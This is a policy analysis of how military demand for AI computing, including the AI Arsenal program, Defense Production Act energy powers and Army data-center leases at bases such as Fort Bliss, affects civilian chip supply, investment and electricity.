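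Even with generous assumptions, American military and intelligence agencies probably spend less than 3.5 percent as much on AI computing as the big technology companies do, and about 1 percent seems more likely. In the two-state game, a state that gave its military 10 percent of its compute counted as restrained. The United States appears to be far below that level, and fully funding AI Arsenal would not by itself bring it to 10 percent.

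Spending is an imperfect measure of use, however. A defense contractor may rent commercial machines to develop a weapon, and an Army office may run its paperwork through a cloud that civilian agencies share. Neither has to appear in the budget as computing power. Cloud companies know how much of their capacity goes to these customers but do not publish the figure, so a gradual shift toward military work in their data centers could go unnoticed for a long time.

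## Does military demand crowd out civilian AI investment or add to it?

If Congress funded AI Arsenal in full, its budget would equal about 4.5 percent of this year's private spending on computing clusters. The program could raise or lower civilian investment, and the change could be larger or smaller than its budget.

Military demand can reduce civilian investment by raising the price of chips, lengthening the wait for them and hiring away engineers. Investors may also hold back if they fear a government will take over their data center. But a military can also be a customer that is sure to pay, and it can fund research that civilian companies later use. Military demand can also give politicians a reason to approve projects they would otherwise block, as the Justice Department's national-security defense of the Mississippi data centers may have done.

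### What a large order does to prices

The price effect depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which chipmakers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity, written here as a positive number, is the percentage by which civilian buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent.

Suppose a military that has bought almost no chips orders chips equal to *s* percent of the market, and the price rises by *p* percent. Those chips have to come from extra production, which equals the supply elasticity times *p*, or from lower civilian purchases, which equal the demand elasticity times *p*. The two amounts must add up to *s*, so *p* equals *s* divided by the sum of the two elasticities.

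If *s* is 4.5, the demand elasticity is 0.5 and production cannot increase, the price rises by 9 percent and civilians buy 4.5 percent fewer chips. If the supply elasticity is 2 instead, the price rises by 1.8 percent and civilians buy 0.9 percent fewer. The elasticities in the table are illustrative because good estimates for AI chips are hard to find.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price rise | Fall in civilian purchases |
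|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 2 | 2.25% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5% | 2.25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1% | 2.25% |

When the supply of chips is fixed, every chip the military gets is one fewer for civilian buyers, however sensitive they are to price. With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, four-fifths of the military's chips come from extra production and one-fifth from reduced civilian purchases.

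Dollar investment figures can hide this crowding out. In the first row, civilian buyers pay 9 percent more per chip and buy 4.5 percent fewer chips, so their total spending rises by about 4 percent. If all $670 billion of private spending went on chips, it would grow to about $697 billion. Anyone who looked only at spending would conclude that military demand had increased civilian investment, even though civilians had less computing power.

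### How fast chip supply can grow

C.C. Wei, the chairman of Nvidia's main manufacturer, TSMC, said in June 2026 that demand had exceeded what the company could supply and that it was speeding up its expansion (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was still short of capacity on its most advanced production lines and in CoWoS, a packaging process that joins an AI processor to its memory. Nvidia and Apple had most of this capacity, but Amazon had recently obtained more of it for its own AI chips. Civilian companies were therefore already competing for a limited supply.

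Packaging seems to be the quicker part to expand. In July, Chen (2026) relayed market talk that TSMC's packaging output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 (*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). But packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive.

New chip plants take time to build. *台积电法说会* (2026), a report on TSMC's October earnings call by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, says the company had nearly 25 projects under construction worldwide. Because demand was so strong, TSMC announced an extra plant in Tainan, Taiwan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. It also moved up production at its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027.

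The supply elasticity is therefore probably close to zero for chips the Pentagon wants next quarter. It is higher for chips ordered a year ahead, and may be well above 1 for chips ordered two years ahead. The 9 percent price rise is a reasonable estimate for a rushed order, and the 1.8 percent rise for one placed well in advance.

TSMC expects its dollar revenue to grow by 44 percent in 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*). The number of chips is probably growing more slowly, because revenue also rises when TSMC charges more or sells more advanced products. If the output of AI chips grew by 30 percent a year, a military order for 4.5 percent of the market would equal about eight weeks of growth. Civilian companies would still get more chips than the year before, but they would reach any given total about two months later than without the order.

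AI Arsenal's one-time funding would give TSMC little reason to build a plant that opens in 2028. The same amount spread over ten years would displace fewer civilian buyers because each year's order would be smaller and suppliers could plan for it.

### Waiting, and worrying about requisition

When chips run short, chipmakers may make customers wait instead of raising prices. In that case, the military's effect depends on its place in the queue. If the military took 4.5 percent of a year's output before anyone else got a chip, every other delivery would slip by about 16 days.

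Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $178 million, so a 16-day delay would cost it roughly $32 million. A 9 percent rise in chip prices would cost the owner much more, about $300 million, because the site's chips cost about $3.3 billion (at $50 billion per gigawatt, two-thirds of it for chips). But the $300 million would go to Nvidia and its suppliers, who could spend some of it on new capacity, whereas nobody receives the money a company loses to a delay.

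Fear of requisition can discourage investment even if no government ever takes a site. In the same model, a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so losing the site for six months would cost the owner up to $1.2 billion. If investors put the chance of this at 1 percent a year and expected no compensation, the expected loss would be $12 million a year, or 0.5 percent of revenue. At 10 percent, it would be $120 million, enough to make some projects unattractive.

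American investors have little reason to assume the higher figure, since the government pays for what it takes under a rated order. Chinese investors have more reason to worry, because China's mobilization law barely addresses lost profits. Private U.S. spending on computing clusters reached $670 billion in the same year that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. Spending might have been higher without the threat, but any deterrent effect was too small to stop the boom.

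### What military research money does to private research

Economists have studied military research spending much more closely than military purchases of chips. The best evidence that this spending draws in private money comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025), which tests whether companies spend more of their own money on research after government funding for research in their industry rises. The paper uses data on industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, and on individual French companies.

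Simply comparing government and private research spending could mislead, because governments may choose to fund industries that were already growing. Moretti and colleagues therefore use predicted changes in defense research funding. When a country's defense research budget grows, they assume that each industry gets a share in line with its past funding. A war scare might therefore raise aerospace funding even if aerospace companies had no promising new ideas. If private research also rises, the government's money is a more likely cause.

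"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" finds that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research leads companies to increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 percent. If a government spends $10 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $50 billion, an extra $1 billion from the government would lead companies to spend another $2.5 billion to $3 billion. The paper also finds that research rises in the same industry abroad, and that productivity improves.

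*The impact of public R&D expenditure on business R&D* (Guellec and Van Pottelsberghe De La Potterie, 2003) compares 17 OECD countries over about two decades. It finds that when governments pay companies to do research, companies usually spend more of their own money on it too, except when the funding is for defense. It also finds that defense research in public laboratories and universities crowds out private research, while civilian public research has no clear effect.

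The two studies address somewhat different questions. If the Pentagon pays aerospace companies to hire 1,000 engineers away from car companies, aerospace research grows and car research shrinks. A comparison of industries can show the gain in aerospace without showing that it caused the loss in car research, while national totals include both. But national totals make it harder to separate the effect of military funding from everything else happening in a country, and the older study, which uses them, relies largely on Cold War data. Moretti and colleagues have the stronger method for showing cause and effect, but the older finding is still a useful warning about scarce staff.

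A third comparison, by three Italian economists, uses American states. ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, summarizes their work in its *Fact of the Week*. The economists found that 1 percent more military research funding leads to 0.11 to 0.14 percent more privately financed research in the medium term. That effect is about a quarter as large as the one Moretti and colleagues found. The comparison has a similar limitation, because a state can attract engineers from its neighbors.

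Engineers are the closest parallel in this literature to scarce chips. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that American government research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defense such as physics and aeronautics. Because physicists take years to train, some of the extra money went to higher salaries rather than more research. Goolsbee estimated that studies that ignore this effect could overstate the benefit of research spending by 30 to 50 percent.

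The positive findings may not carry over to AI Arsenal, because the program mostly buys equipment. If the Pentagon pays for a better way to cool chips, any company that learns of it can use it without taking anything from the Pentagon, but outsiders get no use from chips in a sealed Pentagon building. The spending would also be a much bigger change than the ones in these studies. AI Arsenal starts from zero, so its budget can't be expressed as a percentage increase.

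A smaller program of military research on chip design, cooling or efficient software would be closer to what the studies measured. Even then, the money would have to be steady, since Guellec and Van Pottelsberghe De La Potterie find that public funding has more effect when companies expect it to continue.

### How the military built a market for chips

In one famous case, military purchases helped create a civilian industry. In 1958 and 1959, Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of silicon. The first circuits were far too expensive for most civilian products, but the Air Force wanted them for the Minuteman II missile's guidance system because they were small and light, and NASA wanted them for the Apollo spacecraft's computer.

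The economist John Tilton collected figures on this market in 1971. The government share in the table is mostly military but includes the space program.

| Year | US sales of integrated circuits | Government share | Civilian purchases | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | none | $50.00 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $6 million | $18.50 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $70 million | $5.05 |
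| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $197 million | $2.33 |

Government purchases grew from $4 million to about $115 million over these six years, yet civilian purchases overtook them. Early orders paid for production lines on which engineers learned to make fewer faulty circuits. This lowered the price to $2.33, which was cheap enough for circuits to be used in commercial computers. The government did not have to pay for the original invention to have this effect, because companies could see that a working circuit would sell.

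AI chips in 2026 are in nearly the opposite position from integrated circuits in 1962, when military buyers displaced no civilians because none wanted the circuits at $50. Civilians now buy nearly all AI chips, and their purchases have already funded the learning that lowers production costs. Suppose that the cost of a chip falls by 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubles, a common pattern in manufacturing. If the military added 4.5 percent to that total, the cost would fall by about 1.4 percent. That is small next to the 95 percent fall in the price of integrated circuits, and in a shortage chipmakers might not pass the saving on.

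The history applies better when the military wants a product that has few civilian buyers so far, such as a chip that survives heat and radiation or a model that runs on a drone with no network connection. Mining companies and farms might buy the same product once its price fell.

### What happened when the government stopped civilian production

The United States went much further in the Second World War. The War Production Board, which ran the industrial mobilization, limited or banned the production of civilian goods. Car companies stopped building civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to tanks, aircraft and engines. From 1943 the government divided steel, copper and aluminum among its agencies, which passed their shares to contractors.

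In the clearest American case of crowding out, private investment fell by more than half between 1941 and 1943, while the government paid for many of the new factories itself. But military spending reached about 40 percent of the economy, far beyond the scale of AI Arsenal.

Many historians have argued that the war taught American industry to produce more efficiently. Shipyards, for example, greatly reduced the hours of labor needed to build a Liberty cargo ship. But in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), the economic historian Alexander Field finds that productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell between 1941 and 1945 and had not recovered by 1948.

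Field explains that the government moved companies away from products they had spent decades learning to make. They improved quickly at making bombers, but they started from a low level, and much of what they learned had little use after the war. Shortages made this worse. A factory that ran out of one part had to stop, so managers hoarded materials, which left other factories short.

More encouragingly, Ethan Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, found from the records of wartime aircraft plants that those closest to full capacity raised their productivity most when the government ordered more aircraft. They had no other way to meet the orders. Both findings can be true, because pressure may make one plant more efficient while the economy as a whole loses from the disruption.

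Field's main argument applies only weakly to AI chips. A car factory needed new tools and newly trained workers before it could make tanks, whereas a chip can move from civilian to military work without being rebuilt. The argument about hoarding applies more strongly. If AI companies expected the government to control the supply of chips, each would have a reason to order more than it needed and stockpile the rest. Announcing controls could therefore worsen the shortage before the military received any chips.

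### The boom in defense technology

Private investors are now putting money into military AI without a government order. Katja Bego of Chatham House, a London think tank, cites estimates in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) that defense startups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Private defense investment of all kinds exceeded $48 billion in 2025.

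These numbers are less reliable than they look, though all the sources show that investment rose steeply. The report that Bego cites for them came out in August 2025, so it can't have counted deals from the following months. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026), a critical analysis of the same boom, says that venture capital deals in defense technology grew from $27 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2025. Bego's $48 billion probably measures something close to this, and the $7.7 billion must use a much narrower definition. For Europe, Bego reports that venture-backed investment in dual-use AI grew by around 80 percent, while Phenomenal World reports that defense venture capital grew by around 130 percent.

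Perhaps very little of this money pays for computing power. Drone makers received some of the largest investments, and they spend much of their money on factories and staff. For comparison, Bego puts the big American cloud companies' 2025 spending on data centers and other infrastructure at more than $300 billion.

Government contracts may also encourage companies to keep investing in civilian AI. Bego cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. The companies seem to want the business. Bowne (2023), a legal scholar and military officer, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. The decision-makers found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Their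 answers might be less favorable today, since the study came out three years before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

For the largest companies, military revenue is too small to decide whether to build. The $53 billion over five years is less than $11 billion a year, and many government contracts state a maximum that agencies never spend. Military revenue would matter more if civilian demand collapsed. Phenomenal World argues that AI companies seek military contracts as a hedge against weak profits, and cites a 2025 MIT study in which 95 percent of organizations got no return from generative AI. Demand for AI computing has since outrun supply, so the hedge looks less urgent. But Bego also expects that governments might come under pressure to support the AI market if investors lost confidence, because governments now regard it as strategically important. Military concerns would then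 sustain investment that the market had rejected, including some that deserved to fail.

### Could defense spending help middle powers catch up?

Bego's main argument is that defense spending can serve as industrial policy in countries other than the United States and China. Many of these countries have capable engineers but lack investors who will pay for a company's expansion. A defense ministry can be a startup's first large customer. Its orders help the startup grow, other startups gather nearby, and workers carry ideas from military companies to civilian ones. Bego argues that such spending can help create an AI industry with more than two centers.

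The European Union's members spent about €381 billion on defense in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier. The European Commission has encouraged governments to spend at least 10 percent of their defense budgets on European AI and quantum computing companies, according to Phenomenal World. At the 2025 level of spending, that would be about €38 billion a year. Five new venture funds for defense technology opened in Europe in 2025, bringing the total to 13.

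Israel is Bego's most persuasive example. Its AI industry is the seventh strongest in the world by one ranking, though its economy is only the 29th largest. Many of its technology workers served in the military, and some used what they learned there to start companies. Ukraine may follow, since its companies can test drones in battle and change them within days. But Israel also has strong universities and decades of foreign investment, so the ranking does not show how much military spending contributed.

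South Korea is a more mixed case, and it suggests that a successful arms industry does not guarantee a country much AI computing power. Bego praises the way its government drew large companies and technology firms into arms production, and the country now exports weapons to three continents. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. They estimate that a large data center there takes 40 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States, partly because grid improvements are often late.

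This strategy can also benefit one country while delaying chip purchases in others. Chips are sold on a world market, so if Sweden's armed forces buy 1,000 of them, the company that waits longer may be in Texas or Tokyo, while the contracts and experienced engineers mostly stay in Sweden. Military demand can therefore add to AI investment in a middle power while slightly reducing civilian purchases worldwide. This makes the strategy attractive to each country that tries it, but less so if they all try it at once during a shortage.

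Some of the benefit can also go abroad. An army that runs its software on an American cloud is paying for a data center that Amazon or Microsoft owns. European governments want to prevent this dependence, and rules for the EU's rearmament plan require at least 65 percent of components to come from the EU or associated countries. Europe can meet such a rule more easily for drones than for AI data centers, because the most valuable components of a data center are chips that American companies design and TSMC makes.

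Bego describes these conclusions as speculative and notes that European companies still struggle to raise large sums at later stages. Defense technology investment in the United States is about three times that of NATO's European members combined. The case is plausible for companies that make military software and drones, where a few million euros can matter, but much weaker for the largest AI models, which need sums that few defense ministries outside the two leading powers could spare.

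### Sharing Europe's public computers

Europe's public supercomputers are a smaller and simpler case, because users do not bid against each other for time. EuroHPC, a joint program of the EU and European governments, buys these machines and gives researchers and companies time on them, often for free. Part of the money comes from the EU's research program, Horizon Europe, which is limited to civil applications. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed opening several other funds to dual-use projects, including the Digital Europe program, which also helps pay for the computers. The separation between civilian and defense users has thus begun to weaken, though it is unclear how much time defense users get.

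The effect of military demand on civilian users depends on whether defense users pay for the computing capacity they use. Suppose a machine has 10,000 chips and runs all year, providing 87.6 million chip-hours. If defense projects receive 10 percent of them, civilians lose 8.76 million chip-hours, and some universities and startups have their applications rejected. No price rises to encourage anyone to build more. If defense ministries instead pay for another 2,000 chips and use only half of them, civilian users have 11,000 chips instead of 10,000.

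Little of that money is visible so far. The European Defence Fund has committed a combined €800 million to AI, digital and cyber defense projects. At AI Arsenal's estimated price per chip, the whole sum would buy fewer than 10,000 chips, including the buildings and power supply for them.

The EU has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity, so its civilian users would quickly notice a loss. It plans to add more through AI Gigafactories, very large computing centers that companies would build with public support. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, no construction had begun. If these centers were built sooner for security reasons, civilian researchers could gain even after giving up some of the capacity to the military.

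### Does defense pull capital away from civilian needs?

An article in Phenomenal World makes a broader objection to the boom. Slow growth has left Western investors looking for reliable returns, and rearmament offers state-backed ones. Over the past decade, asset managers have nearly tripled the value of their holdings in the global arms industry. The article argues that governments often cut social spending to make room for military budgets, and that pension funds invest in arms companies. Workers therefore help finance military growth with their savings while also facing cuts to public services.

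The article shows money moving into defense but does not show it leaving civilian AI. It also describes military contracts as a hedge, which implies that they help AI companies keep going. The sums are also too small for a large effect. By the article's figures, venture capital deals in defense technology grew by $23 billion in 2025. Even if all of that money had otherwise gone to civilian data centers, the loss would equal 3.4 percent of this year's spending by the big American technology companies. Those companies pay for data centers mainly from profits and borrowing, so they lose almost nothing when a venture fund switches to drones. A small civilian startup that needs that fund's money is more likely to suffer.

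The crowding-out argument is stronger for public budgets. If European governments did spend €38 billion a year of their defense money on AI and quantum companies, they would have to borrow it, raise taxes, or cut other spending. Civilians would lose nothing if the money came from tanks, but taking it from hospitals or civilian research would harm them even in a year of record AI investment.

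## How does military competition change decisions about electricity for AI?

A company with enough money for a data center may still have to wait for electricity. Before a utility connects a large customer, it studies whether the existing power plants, lines and substations can handle the extra load. If they cannot, someone has to pay for upgrades and wait for the equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, can take more than two years to arrive, and makers of large gas turbines have sold their output years ahead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in.

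The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the Army wants a data center at Fort Bliss, its base in El Paso, Texas, and that the site would need 3 gigawatts by 2029. The local utility, El Paso Electric, can generate about 2.9 gigawatts, and its customers have used just over 2.3 gigawatts at their peak. On its busiest day, the utility would have about 0.6 gigawatts to spare, a fifth of what the site would need, and it has to keep some of that for breakdowns.

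A company can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building a power plant "behind the meter," on its own side of the utility's meter. But it has to buy turbines and transformers from the same manufacturers that supply utilities, so it may still have to wait for a turbine.

Governments issue permits, lend money and own land, and in an emergency they can order power plants to run. A finding that electricity is a matter of national security gives American officials more freedom in all of these decisions.

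### From an energy emergency to a priorities order

The Trump administration has built up its security powers over energy in four steps.

| Date | Action | What it allows | Money attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | National energy emergency | Faster permits under existing emergency rules | None |
| March 2026 | Executive order on Title I of the Defense Production Act | The Energy Department can put energy contracts first | None |
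| April 2026 | Five findings under Title III of the same act | Grants, loans and purchases to expand supply | None |
| August 2026 | Energy Department priorities order | Internal procedures for using the Title I powers | None |

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, in Executive Order 14156. He told agencies to use their existing emergency powers to speed up energy projects. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, can use a shorter procedure for permits to build in wetlands. The order's definition of energy includes oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower, but not wind or solar.

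The March 2026 order extended the Energy Department's authority over energy contracts under Title I, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. A utility building a line to a military site could, for example, use a rated order to get a transformer ahead of a new housing development. The government can also use Title I to maintain fuel supplies. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, it required suppliers to keep selling natural gas to a utility that was close to bankruptcy.

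Title III is for increasing supply. To use it, the president must find that a product is essential to national defense and that industry cannot reasonably meet the need in time without government help. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Energy Department may then offer grants, loans or loan guarantees, buy a stake in a company, or promise to buy what a factory makes. For example, a transformer company may hesitate to build a factory because it fears that the AI boom will end. If the government agrees to buy up to 500 unsold transformers, the company can build with less risk, and the government pays nothing if private customers buy everything the factory makes.

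The five findings Trump signed on April 20 cover grid equipment, natural gas, coal, petroleum and "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure." According to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*, the last category includes engineering, buying and preparing sites, permitting, and finance for the risky early stages of a project. The department could therefore help a power plant long before construction begins.

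ENR, a construction trade publication, also reported that the findings named no projects and included no funding or deadlines. It contrasted them with the Biden administration's heat pump manufacturing program, which was created under the same act and had $250 million and an application date.

The Federation of American Scientists identified three possible sources of money. Congress gave the Defense Production Act $1 billion in 2025, but the Pentagon may already have committed some of it to a deal with MP Materials, a mining company. The Energy Department has $375 million for the transformer supply chain, though it can probably spend that only on supporting work such as planning. The largest possible source is the Pentagon's request for $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act money for fiscal 2027. However, $30 billion of that depends on a stalled reconciliation bill, as does the money for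 AI Arsenal.

If the government spent the full $1 billion building power plants itself, it would get only 0.4 gigawatts, or 13 percent of what Fort Bliss is expected to need. This assumes $2,500 per kilowatt, roughly what new gas plants have recently cost. Loan guarantees would have a larger effect, because the same sum could support several times as much private borrowing.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), approved on August 5, sets out which department officials may approve a rated order. It replaced a 2024 version and traces the department's authority partly to a 2012 executive order, so the March order extended an existing power. An office that wants a rating must usually apply to the department's emergency-response officials, and the program it serves must be found to promote national defense. "National defense" includes energy production and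 the protection of critical infrastructure, so a civilian power plant could qualify even if it doesn't supply a military base.

The department seems wary of using these powers widely. It calls any request to control how energy is distributed across the market "extraordinary" and requires senior officials to take part. It also allows extra checks before anyone places a rated order for fuel or electricity, because of the consequences of intervening in energy markets. The Title I and Title III powers will lapse on December 11 unless Congress extends the Defense Production Act again.

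### Who keeps power in a shortage?

If a region runs short of electricity, the grid operator has to cut off some customers. Utilities normally try to protect hospitals, water systems and similar services. Federal law also has a category for defense.

Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary designates facilities that are critical to the defense of the United States and vulnerable to losing electricity from an outside supplier. The law uses the term "defense critical electric infrastructure" for electric equipment that serves such a facility but belongs to someone else. If the secretary designated an Army base, the term would cover the utility's line to the base but not a power plant that the base owned and ran.

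This status does not by itself give anyone priority for electricity, but it matters once the president declares a grid security emergency. The president can do so when a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack has damaged the grid or is about to. The energy secretary can then issue orders, lasting up to 15 days at a time, for whatever measures are necessary to protect or restore the equipment. The defense facility pays the extra cost.

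An ordinary heat wave does not qualify, but the secretary can respond to one under section 202(c) of the same act, which applies during a war or a shortage of electricity, generating equipment or fuel. It allows the secretary to order plants to run and utilities to deliver power in the way that best meets the emergency and serves the public interest, without ranking military customers above others. The Trump administration has used it since May 2025 to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned closing date. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department also let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers, treating the centers as a source of spare power for other customers.

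In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14299, on advanced nuclear reactors for national security, which could strengthen the position of some AI data centers. The order directs the energy secretary to start designating AI data centers as critical defense facilities where appropriate. This applies to data centers that are, in whole or in part, on Energy Department sites or operated in coordination with them. The electrical equipment that powers them, including reactors, can then count as defense critical electric infrastructure.

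A data center at a national laboratory clearly fits. One at a commercial site might fit if it runs a few jobs for a laboratory and officials interpret "in coordination with" broadly, but an ordinary chatbot data center would not. Fort Bliss does not belong to the Energy Department, so a data center there would need a designation on other grounds. The department does not publish its list of designated facilities, so outsiders cannot tell how widely it has applied the designation.

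Protecting large data centers during a shortage would leave less power for other customers. If an attack left a region with 8 gigawatts to meet 10 gigawatts of demand, and everyone shared the shortage equally, each customer would lose 20 percent of its power. If officials fully protected 1 gigawatt of data centers, everyone else would lose 22 percent, and if they protected 3 gigawatts, everyone else would lose 29 percent. Protecting a few secure laboratories would therefore add little to other customers' losses, but the losses would grow considerably if companies obtained the same status for their largest sites.

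### Power plants and data centers on Army land

The Army's land program goes further than the energy findings, because the Army already owns the sites. In 2025 Trump told several departments to find federal land for data center projects of at least 100 megawatts. According to the property-data company CoStar, the policy is meant to get around land shortages and slow local approvals where data centers usually cluster. The Air Force has a similar program, with sites in states including California, Georgia and Alaska.

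The Army uses enhanced use leases, which let private developers build on land the military wants to keep but does not currently need. The Army's first offer, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), covered Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. In March 2026 the Army conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. These selections allow the companies to negotiate but are not final deals, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026).

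The Army followed this with a round for commercial power plants alone, announced in the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*. The broadest offer came on November 19, 2026, for nine bases:

- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
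- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Sierra Army Depot, California
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah

The terms have changed since the first offer.

| | First data center offer | November offer |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | 50 years | 25 years, with a possible extension |
| Power | A plan for at least 100 megawatts on site | A power plant is compulsory and the data center optional |
| Power for the base | No set number of days reported | Back within an hour of a grid failure, then for at least 14 days |
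| Water | Priority for efficient use | No net use of water; avoid aquifers |
| Deadline for proposals | February 23, 2026 | January 18, 2027 |

The consultancy Strategic Partnerships describes the 100-megawatt condition in the first offer and says bidders also had to show how they would supply a fully built data center within five years. Most of the November terms come from *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (J News Network, 2026) and *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026).

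The 14-day requirement protects the base. If a base needs 50 megawatts and the developer builds a 1-gigawatt plant, the developer has to reserve only 5 percent of the output, plus enough fuel to keep supplying the base if a pipeline also fails. The data center's customers get no such guarantee and might lose service while the base still has power. Fourteen days is also well short of the Pentagon's goal. Cook reports that new rules will require most bases to be able to run without outside supplies for at least three months.

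### Private money on military terms

Developers pay for everything, including removing the buildings at the end of the lease. In its first offer, the Army required projects to be viable without any Army contribution and refused to negotiate the main lease terms. According to Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026), each company was expected to invest billions of dollars. The finished Fort Bliss project may require far more. At $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, 3 gigawatts would cost $150 billion, almost a third of the $477 billion that Carlyle manages for all its investors. Carlyle would almost certainly need large tenants to buy the chips.

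Carlyle would use most of the Fort Bliss capacity for its own business, and the Army would have a more secure part. An Army spokesperson told Truthout that the Army would take its rent as computing capacity instead of cash (*Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*). By law, the rent must be worth at least the market value of the lease.

Market rent for desert land might not buy much computing. If the land at Fort Bliss is worth $100,000 an acre and the yearly rent is 6 percent of its value, the Army would be owed about $8.3 million a year. If using an AI chip for a year costs $25,000, including the building and power, the rent would pay for about 330 chips, while the site's first phase of 100 megawatts could hold around 50,000.

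The Army could reasonably ask for more, because a site with quick approvals is worth much more to a developer than empty desert. Tyson Slocum, who directs the energy program at the advocacy group Public Citizen, worries instead about a "sweetheart deal" that subsidizes developers with cheap public land. The lease terms are not public, so either outcome is possible.

The military also keeps some control after the lease begins. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that the government may keep inspection rights and regulatory authority during construction and operation. In the November offer, the Army's first choice is a physically isolated campus built for Top Secret work, and its second is a large commercial AI site. A developer that accepts the first choice gives up most ordinary customers, while the Army gets a building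 it would not need to convert in a war.

These projects would count as private investment, but some of that investment may have happened without the program. If Carlyle would otherwise have built the same data center on private land in New Mexico, the program has only moved it. The program increases investment if the Army's land and permits make possible a project that would have failed elsewhere, or let a project start sooner.

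The Army's early schedule looks too fast. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, wanted the first phase running by the end of 2027, but the Army expected to finish the environmental review only by the end of 2026. If approval came on January 1, 2027, a project built as fast as the first phase at Abilene would have chips running in February 2028. A typical American project would take until 2029.

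It is also unclear whether the Army has signed the Fort Bliss lease. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* reports that Carlyle has leased the land. But the Army has called the Fort Bliss and Dugway deals "conditional lease awards," and its spokesperson told Truthout that no final lease could be signed before the environmental review was complete.

### Congress and the Army leases

The most detailed objections in Congress come from Veronica Escobar, the Democrat who represents El Paso. In a letter to the Army secretary, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (2026), she asked the Army to slow down and consider a site farther from people's homes. Army officials had told her that locations deeper inside the base would interfere with training. She found this hard to accept, since Fort Bliss is larger than Rhode Island.

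Escobar also pointed out that officials planned to finish the review within months, yet described the project's energy and water plans as too preliminary to discuss. Reviewers can't estimate the pollution from a power plant if nobody has decided what kind of plant it will be. The project's size was also uncertain, since the Army had said 3 gigawatts and Escobar's letter a month later mentioned about 2.5.

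Other members of Congress raised similar concerns in July. Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026) relayed a Politico report that lawmakers were resisting the plans. Prior (2026), in *Pentagon's Military Base Data Center Plans Draw Congressional Scrutiny*, wrote that congressional approval was far from guaranteed. This overstates Congress's control of the leases, because the law already allows the military to lease the land and private companies are paying. Opponents would have to pass a new restriction to stop the leases. They have more power over projects such as AI Arsenal, which cannot begin without money from Congress.

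Prior also reports that defense officials want data centers on bases partly to depend less on commercial cloud companies. That would be a good argument for government-owned data centers, but it is a poor one for the Army leases, under which a private company would own and run the building.

### Would a shortage of compute lose a war?

Fitzgerald told reporters that future warfare would depend largely on collecting and processing huge amounts of data, and that the military needed somewhere to put the equipment. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, made a similar argument for civilian sites in April, saying that every state had an obligation to allow data centers because the country could not "let China win" the technology race.

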